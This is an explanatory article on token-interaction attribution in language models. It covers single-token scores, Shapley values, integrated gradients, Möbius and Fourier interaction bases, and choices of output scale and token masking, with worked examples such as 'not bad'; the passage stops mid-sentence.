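# Token-interaction attribution in instruction-tuned language models: measuring which prompt tokens jointly shape a response

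## Prompts, responses and single-token attribution

Token-interaction attribution methods measure how the words of a prompt act together on a language model's response. They grew out of the simpler practice of single-token attribution, which scores each word's influence separately. Those scores often take little compute, and researchers use them to debug models. The scores are misleading when two words together have an effect that neither has alone, as "not" and "bad" do.

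### Tokens, probabilities and log-odds

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often whole words and sometimes only parts of words. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. The software picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

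A complete response therefore has a probability too. As Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues explain in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026), the chain rule of probability gives it as a product. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y_1, \dots, y_m$,

$$P(y_1,\dots,y_m \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{m} P(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}).$$

Researchers usually work with the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum.

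For a yes-or-no question, a more convenient measure is the log-odds, $\log P(\text{yes}) - \log P(\text{no})$. The two answers are equally probable when the log-odds are 0, and "yes" is about 2.7 times as probable as "no" when they are 1. Softmax divides every token's exponentiated logit by the same constant, which cancels in the subtraction, so the log-odds equal the difference between the two logits. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) relies on this because commercial services that hide a model's logits may still return log-probabilities for a few likely tokens. The study had to exclude the Claude and GPT-5 families because they return no log-probabilities.

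### Instruction tuning and the chat template

A base model, which has only been pre-trained, continues whatever text it receives. If it is given a question, it may well produce more questions. Instruction tuning trains it further to follow instructions. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines training checkpoints of the open model Olmo-3-7B-Think, whose further training has three stages. Supervised fine-tuning uses example responses, direct preference optimization uses pairs of better and worse responses, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses tasks whose answers a program can check.

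The software that runs an instruction-tuned model wraps the user's words in a chat template: a marker that opens the user's turn, the words themselves, a marker that closes the turn, and another that opens the assistant's turn. The response starts after that last marker. Template tokens are input like any other, so attribution methods score them too, and the scores can be very large. Tan and colleagues set such special tokens aside before comparing scores, because their influence is often out of proportion to their content.

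### Masking and the value function

Attribution usually starts from the question of what the model would have done without a given token. Masking a token means removing it or replacing it with a neutral stand-in, then running the model again.

In this example, the prompt is "Capital of France", the response is "Paris", and each word is treated as one token. $N$ is the set of all prompt tokens, and $S$ is the subset left in place while the rest are masked. The value function $v(S)$ is a single number recorded from the model when only $S$ is visible, here the log-probability of "Paris". $v(N)$ is therefore the value for the whole prompt, and $v(\emptyset)$ is the value when all of the user's words are masked. If only "Capital" and "of" remain, other capital cities become plausible answers too, so $v$ should drop. The model does not generate a new response for each masked prompt, so $v$ always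 measures how probable the original response is.

A prompt of $n$ tokens has $2^n$ possible sets of tokens, so three tokens give eight sets and thirty give more than a billion. The results also depend on how one masks a token and which output one records.

### Scoring one token at a time

The most direct score is leave-one-out, $v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$, which measures how far the value falls when token $i$ alone is masked. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) defines a set of tokens as influencing a response if removing them would substantially change what the model generates. Shilpika and colleagues remove a token by averaging over every token that could have stood in its position, weighted by the model's probabilities.

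Leave-one-out has an obvious blind spot. If a prompt states the same fact twice, masking either statement may change almost nothing, and both get a score near zero even though the answer depends on the fact. The Shapley value, which comes from cooperative game theory, avoids this by testing each token in every possible company:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{1}{n\binom{n-1}{|S|}}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

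The Shapley value of token $i$ is the average change in $v$ when that token is added to the prompt. The average is taken over all possible orders of adding the tokens, starting from an empty prompt. The scores add up to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$, the whole effect of the prompt. An exact calculation needs all $2^n$ values of $v$, so researchers have to sample for long prompts.

Gradients avoid the repeated masking. Inside the model each token is a list of numbers, its embedding, and one backward pass through the network gives the rate at which the output score $F$ changes with each of those numbers. Gradient times input multiplies each rate by the number itself and adds up the products for the token:

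$$\text{GI}_i = \sum_k x_{ik}\,\frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial x_{ik}}.$$

This is very cheap, but it measures the slope only at the actual input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan give a simple counterexample in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). Let a function of one variable rise from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stay flat after that. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so the score is zero, although $x$ accounts for the entire output. Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the slopes along a straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the input:

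$$\text{IG}_i = \sum_k (x_{ik} - x'_{ik}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_{ik}}\, d\alpha.$$

In the counterexample, the slope is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second, so the integral is one half. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives the right answer, 1. In general, the scores sum to $F(x) - F(x')$. For text, the usual baseline sets every embedding to zero, and 20 to 300 gradient calculations are normally enough.

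Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output score backward through the network one layer at a time, dividing each unit's share among the units that fed it, until the shares reach the input tokens. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) gives suitable rules for the attention layers of modern language models, and applying them takes about as much computation as a single backward pass.

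Those attention layers let a model draw on earlier tokens when it computes the next one, and each of their many "heads" assigns a visible weight to every earlier token. The raw weights are poor evidence of influence. Chlenski and colleagues took 3,270 yes-or-no questions with accompanying passages and removed the sentences one by one. Averaged attention weights agreed closely between open models, with a median $r^2$ of 0.90, but attention in one model accounted for only about half a percent of the variation in removal effects in another. Some heads are still informative, though plain averaging seems to obscure them. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used masking experiments to learn how much to rely on each head, and the weighted combination performed about as well as methods that repeat the masking for every prompt, with a fraction of the computation.

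### What single-token scores can do

Tan and colleagues ran the most realistic test so far, asking whether attribution can explain the mistakes that models make on standard benchmarks. They collected failures in instruction following, mathematics, coding and long agentic tasks, mostly from small models in the Qwen3 series. For each failure, four other language models proposed the first token at which the response went wrong, and human annotators checked the proposals. They then looked for an alternative token that would have corrected the response, and used AttnLRP to attribute the difference between the logits of the wrong token and the alternative to the input tokens. A positive score means that an input token favoured the mistake.

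One prompt asked for a Japanese travel itinerary in Shakespearean style and forbade commas. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, began with "In the land of thy golden halls" and then wrote a comma, where "and" would have followed the rule. The word "commas" in the prompt clearly counted against writing a comma in the larger Qwen3-4B, but not in Qwen3-0.6B. On all four benchmarks, the most common pattern was that models gave too little weight to relevant tokens. On three of them, the attribution scores alone were enough to show the fault in most cases, but many of the mathematical errors remained unexplained even after a more detailed analysis.

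The researchers also tested the scores on 60 randomly selected failures by masking the highest-scoring input tokens until the model no longer preferred the wrong token. AttnLRP worked every time and required masking 1.7 tokens on average. An older variant of relevance propagation required 2.0, while a plain gradient required 3.7 and failed in a few cases. For comparison, prompts in the agentic benchmark average more than 12,000 tokens.

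Still, I would not read too much into the 100 percent success rate. A flip counted as a success whenever the model switched away from the wrong token, even if it switched to another wrong one, and there was no comparison run with randomly chosen tokens.

The 60 cases also come from a filtered pool, since only 17 to 41 percent of the failures on each benchmark yielded a clean pair of wrong and right tokens. Interpreting the scores also takes judgement. Two annotators who sorted the cases independently agreed on 47 to 71 percent of them, depending on the benchmark. After aligning their definitions, they agreed on 88 percent in a further round on coding problems.

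### "Her acting never fails to impress"

In the ban on commas, the word "commas" counts against a comma only because "not allowed" comes before it, but single-token attribution scores each word separately. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives a clearer example, the review sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Its value function is the logit for "positive" in a sentiment classifier, a small fine-tuned DistilBERT model that is not instruction-tuned. Masking "never" turns the logit negative, which is correct for acting that fails to impress. Single-token methods still give "never" and "fails" a positive score each, as if each word expressed praise on its own.

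Some invented numbers show why. Keep the other four words in place, set the score without "never" and "fails" to zero, and compare two imaginary models:

| Kept from the pair | $v$ in model A | $v$ in model B |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 |
| "never" only | −1 | 2 |
| "fails" only | −2 | 1 |
| both | 3 | 3 |

In model B the words work separately, and their effects of 2 and 1 add up to 3. In model A each word on its own lowers the score, and only the pair raises it. The Shapley values are 2 for "never" and 1 for "fails" in both models. For "never" in model A, the two possible orders give changes of −1 and 5, which average 2. These values are exact, so more computation would not distinguish the models. Leave-one-out does distinguish them, but in model A it gives 5 for "never" and 4 for "fails". These total 9, although the pair raised the score by only 3, because leave-one-out counts the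 joint effect twice.

Integrated gradients have a similar difficulty. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of zero and inputs of 1 and 3. If either input is zero, the output is zero. Integrated gradients give all the credit to the first input, while the Shapley value splits it evenly. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective". Both methods have to divide credit between the inputs for an effect that requires both. In their conclusion, the researchers acknowledge that they have not addressed interactions between inputs.

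Cohen-Wang and colleagues defend adding up the scores of individual parts of a prompt, because the sum often predicts the effect of masking several parts quite well. Results on film reviews look less favourable to this approach. In a comparison on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) reports that every competing attribution method got sharply worse on reviews, where the sentiment is spread over many words. The paper's own method kept a large lead there, though, so spread-out evidence may be a different problem from words that work together. Instruction-tuned models do show words working together. Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli, in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026), found that in a prompt for Gemma 3 the word "pulmonary" received more weight when "embolism" was also present.

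A list of single-token scores cannot represent such a dependence. We need a way to measure the joint effect of several tokens on a response. We also need to know whether the resulting number describes the model or only the way someone chose to mask the prompt and divide the credit.

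## What it means for tokens to interact

Two tokens interact when the effect of one depends on whether the other is present. Measuring this for a pair takes four runs of the model, with the rest of the prompt held fixed: one with both tokens, one with only the first, one with only the second and one with neither. The interaction is

$$I = v(\text{both}) - v(\text{first}) - v(\text{second}) + v(\text{neither}).$$

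If neither token's effect depended on the other, including both instead of neither would change the output by the sum of their separate effects, and $I$ would be zero. A positive value means the joint effect is larger than that sum (synergy), and a negative value means it is smaller (redundancy).

Geneticists calculate the same quantity for pairs of mutations and call it epistasis. Poelwijk, Krishna and Ranganathan (2016), in *The Context-Dependence of Mutations*, stress that one must first define independence. Here, independence means that effects add up on the scale of $v$, so changing the output scale can change the interaction.

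### The "not bad" calculation

Suppose a model has to judge whether "The film was not bad" is a positive review, and $v$ is the log-odds of "positive" over "negative". The numbers are invented, and the other words stay in place.

| Kept from the pair | $v$ |
|---|---|
| neither | 0 |
| "not" only | −1 |
| "bad" only | −3 |
| both | +1 |

The interaction is $1 - (-1) - (-3) + 0 = +5$. Adding the separate effects would predict a score of −4, and the actual score of 1 is 5 higher. Each word's effect also increases by 5 when the other word is present. "Not" lowers the score by 1 when "bad" is masked and raises it by 4 when "bad" is present. "Bad" lowers the score by 3 without "not" and raises it by 2 with it.

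The Shapley value averages these changes. "Not" gets the average of −1 and +4, which is +1.5, and "bad" gets the average of −3 and +2, which is −0.5. The two values add up to +1, the whole effect of the pair, but they don't show the interaction of 5 separately. Each word's value includes half of it: $-1 + 2.5 = 1.5$ for "not" and $-3 + 2.5 = -0.5$ for "bad".

The Shapley values do not determine the interaction, just as they did not for the two imaginary models of "never fails". The interaction could even be negative. Two words that add 11.5 and 9.5 on their own and have an interaction of −20 also get Shapley values of +1.5 and −0.5.

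*Learning to Understand* (Kang, Erginbas et al., 2024) found the same structure in a BERT sentiment classifier given the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". The words "never" and "fails" each had a strongly negative effect alone but a strongly positive effect together.

### Sets of any size

The pairwise difference is a special case of the Möbius coefficient, which exists for every set of tokens $S$:

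$$m(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v(T).$$

The sum runs over all the ways of keeping some, all or none of the tokens in $S$, with everything else masked. The sign is positive if an even number of the set's tokens are missing and negative if an odd number are. For three tokens $a$, $b$ and $c$,

$$m(abc) = v(abc) - v(ab) - v(ac) - v(bc) + v(a) + v(b) + v(c) - v(\emptyset).$$

The three-way coefficient for tokens $a$, $b$ and $c$ is the interaction of $a$ and $b$ with $c$ present, minus their interaction with $c$ masked. It measures how much a third token changes the way the other two interact.

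The coefficients also lead back to the outputs. The inversion formula is

$$v(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} m(T),$$

so the output for any masked prompt is the sum of the coefficients of all the sets that are still complete. In the "not bad" example the coefficients are 0 for the empty set, −1 for "not", −3 for "bad" and +5 for the pair, and they add up to +1. With "not" masked, only the empty set and "bad" remain, which gives −3.

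These coefficients are the only numbers that satisfy the inversion formula for every $S$. The output for the fully masked prompt determines the empty set's coefficient, each output with a single token unmasked determines that token's coefficient, and the coefficients of larger sets follow in order of size. Li and Zhang (2023), in *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs*, call these coefficients AND interactions because each one contributes only when every token in its set is present.

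The Shapley value has a simple form in these terms:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \ni i} \frac{m(S)}{|S|}.$$

Each token in a set receives an equal share of the set's coefficient, regardless of what the tokens do separately. In "not bad", each token receives half of the 5, and the same rule applies to sets of any size.

A prompt of $n$ tokens has $2^n$ Möbius coefficients, which is why most practical methods condense them into scores for pairs or other small sets. The definition also has an odd feature in long prompts. The coefficient of a pair in a 30-token prompt describes a text in which the other 28 tokens are missing. One can instead keep some background set $T$ in place and calculate

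$$\Delta_{ij}v(T) = v(T \cup \{i,j\}) - v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T \cup \{j\}) + v(T).$$

*Faith-Shap* (2022) describes this quantity, the discrete derivative, as the joint effect of two features compared with their individual effects. It equals the pair's Möbius coefficient when the background is empty, but may be quite different with other backgrounds.

### Importance, co-occurrence and attention

Two tokens can both be important without interacting. If "dull" lowers a review's score by 2, "overlong" lowers it by 3, and together they lower it by 5, both words matter but their interaction is zero. *Shapley Sets* (2023) gives an example in which interacting and non-interacting inputs get the same importance score. In the function $X_1 + 2X_2X_3$, with all three inputs equal to 1 and a baseline of zero, each input has a Shapley value of 1. But $X_1$ contributes independently, while $X_2$ and $X_3$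 have an effect only together. Resetting either $X_2$ or $X_3$ to zero lowers the output by 2, while resetting $X_1$ lowers it by 1.

Words that often occur together in the training text do not necessarily interact, because interaction is a property of the model's output on one prompt. Researchers can easily confuse frequency with interaction when they study phrases. *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?* (2022) reports that in earlier collections of two-word phrases, the more frequent phrases also tended to be the ones whose meaning people could work out from their parts. The study therefore matched each idiom with ordinary phrases of the same grammatical structure and similar frequency. For example, it matched "sail under false colors" with "distribute among poor parishioners".

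Attention weights are an imperfect substitute for measuring interaction, even though the model already computes one for each position's use of another. An attention head multiplies each weight by a vector computed from the earlier token, so a large weight on a small vector contributes little. *Contribution Weights* (2026) found that the contribution of the first token in a text, which often attracts a lot of attention, depends mainly on that vector. For later tokens, the weight and the vector both matter. In *Self-Attention Attribution* (2020), a separator token in a fine-tuned BERT model had large attention scores but little influence on the prediction.

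An attention link can influence the response without indicating an interaction, because its effect may simply add to the others. Two tokens can also interact with no attention between them, since the last position can receive information from each one separately and a later layer can combine it.

### Idioms

In "sit down and take it easy", Li and Zhang treat the idiom's three words, "take", "it" and "easy", as one AND interaction, because masking any one of them removes the meaning "calm down".

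Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues (2024), in *Knowing Your Nonlinearities*, looked for such effects in GPT-2 and BERT, two older models without instruction tuning. They replaced tokens with padding and calculated the pairwise difference for the model's whole vector of outputs. Their scores are the length of the resulting vector, so they measure the strength of an interaction but not its sign.

Distance was the main influence on interaction strength. Interactions were weaker when the two tokens were further apart and when the predicted word was further from the pair, so the researchers compared pairs at equal distances. In BERT, pairs within a fixed expression such as "break a leg" interacted more strongly than average at all distances. In GPT-2 this was true only at longer distances. At shorter distances, other influences seemed to outweigh the effect of the idiom.

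BERT also showed weaker interactions between pieces of the same word, which the researchers attribute to how predictable the pieces are from their context. So tokens that readers see as a unit do not always interact strongly. An interaction is the difference between the tokens' combined effect on one model's output and the sum of their separate effects, and an idiom is only one possible cause of that difference.

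### Repeated instructions

Suppose that a prompt begins and ends with "Answer in French", and treat each copy as one unit. Let $v$ be 0 without the instruction and 4 with one copy or both. Leave-one-out misses the instruction's effect and gives each copy a score of 0, because removing either copy alone leaves $v$ at 4. The Shapley value of each copy is 2. The interaction between the copies is $4 - 4 - 4 + 0 = -4$, which is negative because their effects overlap.

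Different words can also overlap in this way. In a case study from *JoPA* (2024), a prompt contained "publishing", "publish" and "book", and masking any one of them left much of their shared information in the prompt.

*One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often redundancy misleads a masking test. It used questions about long documents that state the required fact more than once, for example in a chart and again in a sentence. Three of the four models read images of the pages, and the fourth read the text. The researchers first masked the location that the benchmark lists as the source, then every copy they had found.

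Depending on the model, 76 to 94 percent of correct answers stayed correct after the first mask, and 20 to 53 percent after the second. For 41 to 56 percent of the answers, masking one location suggested no dependence, but masking all the copies made the answer wrong. Random masks of the same area had a much smaller effect. The percentages come from only 25 to 32 questions per model, selected because they contained copies, so they are weak evidence of how common the problem is. Some answers probably stayed correct after the second mask because the fact was still visible in a figure or logo.

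Yuan and colleagues also fitted a linear formula to the text model's output under random masks. The listed source received about a third of the score it would have had without copies, and all the copies together received about as much as a single source normally does. The formula had divided the credit, much as the Shapley value does. No combination of masks could show which copy the model had used. A negative interaction shows only that two passages can replace each other.

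A second copy can sometimes help. In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) repeated whole prompts for Gemini, GPT, Claude and DeepSeek models with reasoning switched off. Performance improved in 47 of 70 tests and got worse in none. In these models a token can draw only on earlier tokens, so a second copy lets every part of the prompt draw on every other part. If the second "Answer in French" raised $v$ from 4 to 5, the copies would still overlap, with an interaction of −3, but each would have a positive leave-one-out score of 1.

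### What the sign can show

The sign of an interaction, and therefore whether it is called "synergy" or "redundancy", depends on which answer one scores. If $v$ measured the log-odds of "negative" instead of "positive", every number in the "not bad" table would change sign and the interaction would be −5.

Li and Zhang's example of overlapping words is "I think this movie is boring and disappointing", where either adjective is enough to make the review negative. If each word alone lowers the score from 0 to −3, and both together also give −3, the interaction is $-3 + 3 + 3 + 0 = +3$. The formula classifies this as synergy, although the words are redundant. When both tokens lower the score, one has to reverse the synergy and redundancy labels or score the opposite answer.

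An interaction of zero is also ambiguous. *Quantifying redundancies and synergies with measures of inequality* (2024) interprets the pairwise difference as synergy minus redundancy, so the sign shows only which is larger. Two tokens that overlap by 2 and also contribute 2 through their combination would have an interaction of zero. Separating synergy from redundancy requires defining what counts as overlap, because the four outputs alone do not determine it.

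### A condition with three words

Suppose a prompt consists of the instruction "Reply YES only if the list contains red, green and blue", followed by a list of those three words. We can mask the list words but not the instruction. Let $v$ be 6 when all three list words are present and 0 otherwise.

No single word or pair of words has an effect by itself, and every Möbius coefficient is zero except $m(\text{red, green, blue}) = 6$. A search that tested single words and then pairs against a fully masked list would find no effect. Poelwijk and colleagues make the same point about mutations, where the absence of pairwise terms does not rule out a three-way term.

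If we start from the complete list instead, masking any one word lowers the score by 6. Leave-one-out therefore finds all three words, but its scores add up to 18 when the total effect is only 6. The interaction between "red" and "green" is also 6 if "blue" is in the list, but zero if "blue" is masked.

### AND, OR and parity

The Möbius coefficients describe the outputs as a sum of AND terms. Other building blocks work equally well. An OR term contributes when at least one token of its set is present, and Li and Zhang show that OR terms can also reproduce every output exactly. Their coefficients are

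$$m_{\text{OR}}(S) = -\sum_{L \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|L|}\, v(N \setminus L)$$

for any non-empty $S$, and $v(\emptyset)$ for the empty set. This calculation starts from the full prompt and removes tokens, whereas the AND calculation starts from an empty prompt and adds them. For a single token, the OR coefficient is simply the leave-one-out score.

The Fourier transform uses parity functions. The parity function of a set $T$ is +1 when an even number of its tokens are masked and −1 when an odd number are. The Fourier coefficient of $T$ is the average of $v$ times that function over all $2^n$ masked prompts:

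$$\hat v(T) = \frac{1}{2^n} \sum_{S \subseteq N} (-1)^{|T \setminus S|}\, v(S), \qquad v(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq N} (-1)^{|T \setminus S|}\, \hat v(T).$$

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) counts the kept tokens instead of the masked ones, which reverses the sign for sets with an odd number of tokens.

Such a choice of building blocks is called a basis. The "not bad" outputs have these coefficients in the three bases:

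| Token set | AND (Möbius) | OR | Parity (Fourier) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | −0.75 |
| "not" | −1 | +4 | +0.75 |
| "bad" | −3 | +2 | −0.25 |
| "not" and "bad" | +5 | −5 | +1.25 |

The coefficients in every column reproduce the same four outputs. In the AND column, the coefficient for "bad" is three times as large as the one for "not", but in the parity column the ratio is reversed. The coefficient for "not" also changes sign. The AND coefficient for "not" is its effect when "bad" is missing, the OR coefficient is its effect when "bad" is present, and the parity coefficient is half the average of those two effects.

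A description that is short in one basis may be very long in another. Here are the numbers of non-zero coefficients for three simple rules about $n$ tokens:

| The output depends on whether | AND terms | OR terms | Parity terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| all $n$ tokens are present | 1 | $2^n - 1$ | $2^n$ |
| at least one is present | $2^n - 1$ | 1 | $2^n$ |
| an even number are masked | $2^n$ | $2^n$ | 1 |

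Representing an AND of ten tokens takes one Möbius coefficient or 1,024 Fourier coefficients, each equal to 1/1,024 of the effect. Erginbas, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Sparse Möbius Transforms for Learning Polynomials*, give this difference as their reason for working with AND terms. A parity function is the reverse, needing only one Fourier coefficient. Its Möbius coefficients double in size with each added token, up to 1,024 for the full set of ten, which also makes them sensitive to noise. Chains of negations behave roughly like parity, since two negations cancel and a third reverses the meaning again.

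Parity functions do have the mathematical advantage of being orthogonal, which means that the product of two different parity functions averages to zero over all masked prompts (Grabisch and Labreuche, 2016, *A note on the Sobol' indices and interactive criteria*). Their squared coefficients therefore divide the variance of the outputs without overlap. In the "not bad" example, the pair accounts for 71 percent of the variance, "not" for 26 percent and "bad" for 3 percent. The squared coefficients of AND terms do not divide the variance this way, because the terms overlap. Any prompt that contains "not bad" also contains "bad".

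The basis can create a pattern that looks like a property of the model. Butler and colleagues found that large Fourier coefficients for bigger sets usually came with large coefficients for their subsets, both in a sentiment classifier and in a model that matches images with captions. A single AND of three tokens would produce the same pattern, because all eight of its Fourier coefficients are equal, even though the model has learned only one interaction.

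All of the bases reconstruct the outputs exactly, so we can't use reconstruction to tell which one is right. Li and Zhang prefer the shortest description, so they split $v$ into one part for AND terms and another for OR terms, choosing the split that minimizes the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. This is a sensible way to produce a readable explanation, and a repeated instruction looks simpler as one OR term than as three AND terms. But a short formula may differ from how the network computes its answer.

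The choice matters even for a question about two words. In the list of colours, the AND basis gives "red" and "green" an interaction of 0, because it compares outputs with "blue" masked. With "blue" present, the pairwise difference is 6, and the OR coefficient is -6. The Fourier coefficient is 0.75, a quarter of the average pairwise difference with and without "blue", which is 3. All of these numbers are correct, so a claim that "red" and "green" interact with a strength of 3 has no definite meaning until the basis and the background are stated.

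## Scoring a response and removing a token

The definition of an interaction depends on $v$ as well as on the basis and the background. Defining $v$ means choosing which output to record and what the model receives in place of a missing token. Either choice can change the size of an interaction, and sometimes its sign.

### One answer token or a whole response

The simplest score uses one token. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, gave open models multiple-choice questions and recorded $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct answer token. These log-odds compare the correct answer with every other token in the vocabulary, while the log-odds of "yes" over "no" compare only two tokens. If masking part of a question makes the model likely to begin with "Sorry", the first measure drops, but the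 second may not change.

For longer responses, Shilpika and colleagues add up the log-probabilities of all the tokens. They feed the original response back to the model one token at a time, even if the model would now generate something different. The result describes a single response, so they also have to choose which response to score. When they sampled responses randomly, they ran each prompt 500 times and kept the most frequent response.

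Baniecki and colleagues instead take the logit of the generated token at each step and average over up to 100 response tokens. But adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so two prompt tokens could interact strongly in one logit without affecting the response.

The average log-probability is the sum divided by the number of response tokens. For a given response, the sum and the average produce the same signs and the same ranking of interactions. They differ when we compare responses of different lengths, because the sum has more terms for a longer response.

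An average can also hide a change in the part of the response that matters. Suppose a model answers "No" and then gives a 99-token explanation. If masking a word lowers the log-probability of "No" by 5 and changes nothing else, the average falls by only 0.05. The later tokens often depend less on the prompt, since the model has already been given the "No" and can predict much of the explanation from it.

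### The same effects on three scales

*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (2024) lists further ways to combine the response tokens' probabilities, including their product and geometric mean. These are the exponentials of the summed and averaged log-probabilities, and taking the exponential changes the interactions between prompt tokens. Suppose two prompt tokens each double the probability of a response, from 0.1 with neither token to 0.2 with one of them and 0.4 with both. Their interaction is zero in log-probability but 0.1 in probability.

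The log-odds behave differently again. Suppose that only two answers are possible, the log-odds start at 0, and each of two tokens adds 2:

| Kept from the pair | Log-odds | Log-probability | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | −0.693 | 0.500 |
| first only | 2 | −0.127 | 0.881 |
| second only | 2 | −0.127 | 0.881 |
| both | 4 | −0.018 | 0.982 |
| interaction | 0 | −0.457 | −0.280 |

The tokens do not interact in log-odds, but they look redundant on the other two scales. A probability cannot exceed 1, and the first token has already raised it to 0.881, so the second can add at most 0.119.

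The interaction in probability also depends on the starting log-odds. If they start at −4 and each token again adds 2, the probabilities are 0.018 with neither token, 0.119 with either one alone and 0.500 with both, so the interaction is now +0.280. The same two effects, additive in log-odds, look redundant when the answer is already likely and synergistic when it is unlikely.

Log-odds have no ceiling, which is a good reason to prefer them, but a model may not combine evidence by adding log-odds. Some interactions keep their sign on every scale that preserves the order of the outputs. In the "not bad" example, "bad" reverses the effect of "not". Every such scale preserves this reversal, so the interaction is positive in log-odds, log-probabilities and probabilities. An interaction without such a reversal may come from the choice of scale alone.

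### When the masked prompt would get a different response

All of these scores measure only the original response, so they do not show what the model would write instead. If "France" is masked in "Capital of France", the model might name another capital, and if "Capital" is masked, it might describe the country. The log-probability of "Paris" could fall by the same amount in both cases.

The scores also penalize changes in wording. If the original response was "The capital is Paris" and a masked prompt would produce just "Paris", $v$ falls even though the answer is the same. *Multi-Level Explanations* points out that masking can make the original response so improbable that a service that returns log-probabilities for only the most likely tokens may not return the ones needed.

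The alternative is to let the model answer each masked prompt and compare the new response with the original. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (Vitale, Nguyen-Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier program, TokenSHAP, that does this by comparing weighted word counts. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) uses a second model to turn each response into a single embedding, then measures the similarity of the two embeddings. In its demonstration, GPT-4.1 mini named the most likely disease from a list of symptoms, and the score showed how much its answer changed when some symptoms were missing.

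Similarity scoring works without access to probabilities, but it only roughly tracks meaning. "The clause binds the supplier" and "The clause does not bind the supplier" share most of their words but contradict each other. The score also measures only how much a response has changed, so two masked prompts that lead to opposite mistakes can get the same score. The scale has a ceiling, as probability does, because no response can be more similar to the original than an exact copy.

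### Random responses

Generating new responses usually involves random sampling, which breaks one of the guarantees of the Shapley value. For two tokens, the Shapley values are

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\bigl[v(1)-v(\emptyset)\bigr] + \tfrac12\bigl[v(12)-v(2)\bigr], \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12\bigl[v(2)-v(\emptyset)\bigr] + \tfrac12\bigl[v(12)-v(1)\bigr].$$

They add up to $v(12)-v(\emptyset)$ because $v(1)$ and $v(2)$ each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. If the program queries the model again for each formula, it may get 0.6 for $v(1)$ in the first and 0.5 in the second, which makes the total too high by 0.05.

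Naudot and colleagues solve this by storing the first result for each set of tokens and reusing it. The stored numbers satisfy all the usual Shapley guarantees, and for ten symptoms the number of queries falls from 10,240 to 1,024. However, the model then appears less random than it is. Averaging several responses for each set gives a steadier estimate, but the scores add up exactly only if the program stores each average and reuses it instead of drawing new responses each time the set comes up.

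A token that never changes the output provably gets a score of zero, even when responses are random. This guarantee offers little protection in practice because it applies only if every measured output is the same with and without the token, and random variation will usually make an irrelevant token seem to change something.

Interactions are more sensitive to this noise than single-token scores. If each output has an independent random error with standard deviation $\sigma$, a leave-one-out score has an error of about $1.4\sigma$, because it combines two outputs. A pairwise interaction combines four and has an error of $2\sigma$. A Möbius coefficient for $k$ tokens combines $2^k$ outputs, so its error is $2^{k/2}\sigma$, or $32\sigma$ for ten tokens.

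Scoring a fixed response avoids sampling, but the scores can still vary. Shilpika and colleagues report that log-probabilities can differ slightly between runs on a GPU even when the generated text is identical, because the hardware may add numbers in a different order and round them differently. They had to use software settings that make runs repeatable, which slowed the calculation.

### Four ways to remove "not"

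The second choice is how to make a token absent. The instruction "Do not mention the price" shows why this is difficult:

| Method | What the model receives without "not" |
|---|---|
| Deletion | "Do mention the price" |
| Mask token | "Do", a placeholder, "mention the price" |
| Blocked attention | all five words, but no position can draw on "not" |
| Averaging | "Do not mention the price", "Do you mention the price" and so on, weighted by probability |

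Deleting the negation from a ban leaves a fluent instruction to do the opposite. The score then measures the difference between a ban and a request, when it was meant to measure the difference between a ban and no ban. Replacing the negation with a placeholder leaves a visible gap, and a capable model may infer the missing word.

Some invented numbers show how the removal method changes an interaction. Let $v$ be the log-odds that the response mentions the price, and suppose $v$ is −4 for the full instruction and 0 whenever "price" is missing. If deleting "not" raises $v$ to +4, the interaction between "not" and "price" is $-4 - 0 - 4 + 0 = -8$. If replacing "not" with a placeholder raises $v$ only to −1, because the model assigns some probability to "not" being the missing word, the interaction is $-4 - 0 + 1 + 0 = -3$.

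Deleting a token also moves all the later tokens forward and may change how the tokenizer splits the remaining text. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) avoids both problems by blocking attention to the token. The token stays in the sequence, but no position can draw on it. The block has to apply while the model reads the prompt as well as while it writes the response. Otherwise, the word "mention" would already have picked up information from "not" and could pass it on. Blocking also requires access to the model's internals, which commercial services do not offer.

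The last method in the table is the averaging that Shilpika and colleagues use, which treats absence as not knowing which token was there. For the original response $y$, with $w$ running over the whole vocabulary,

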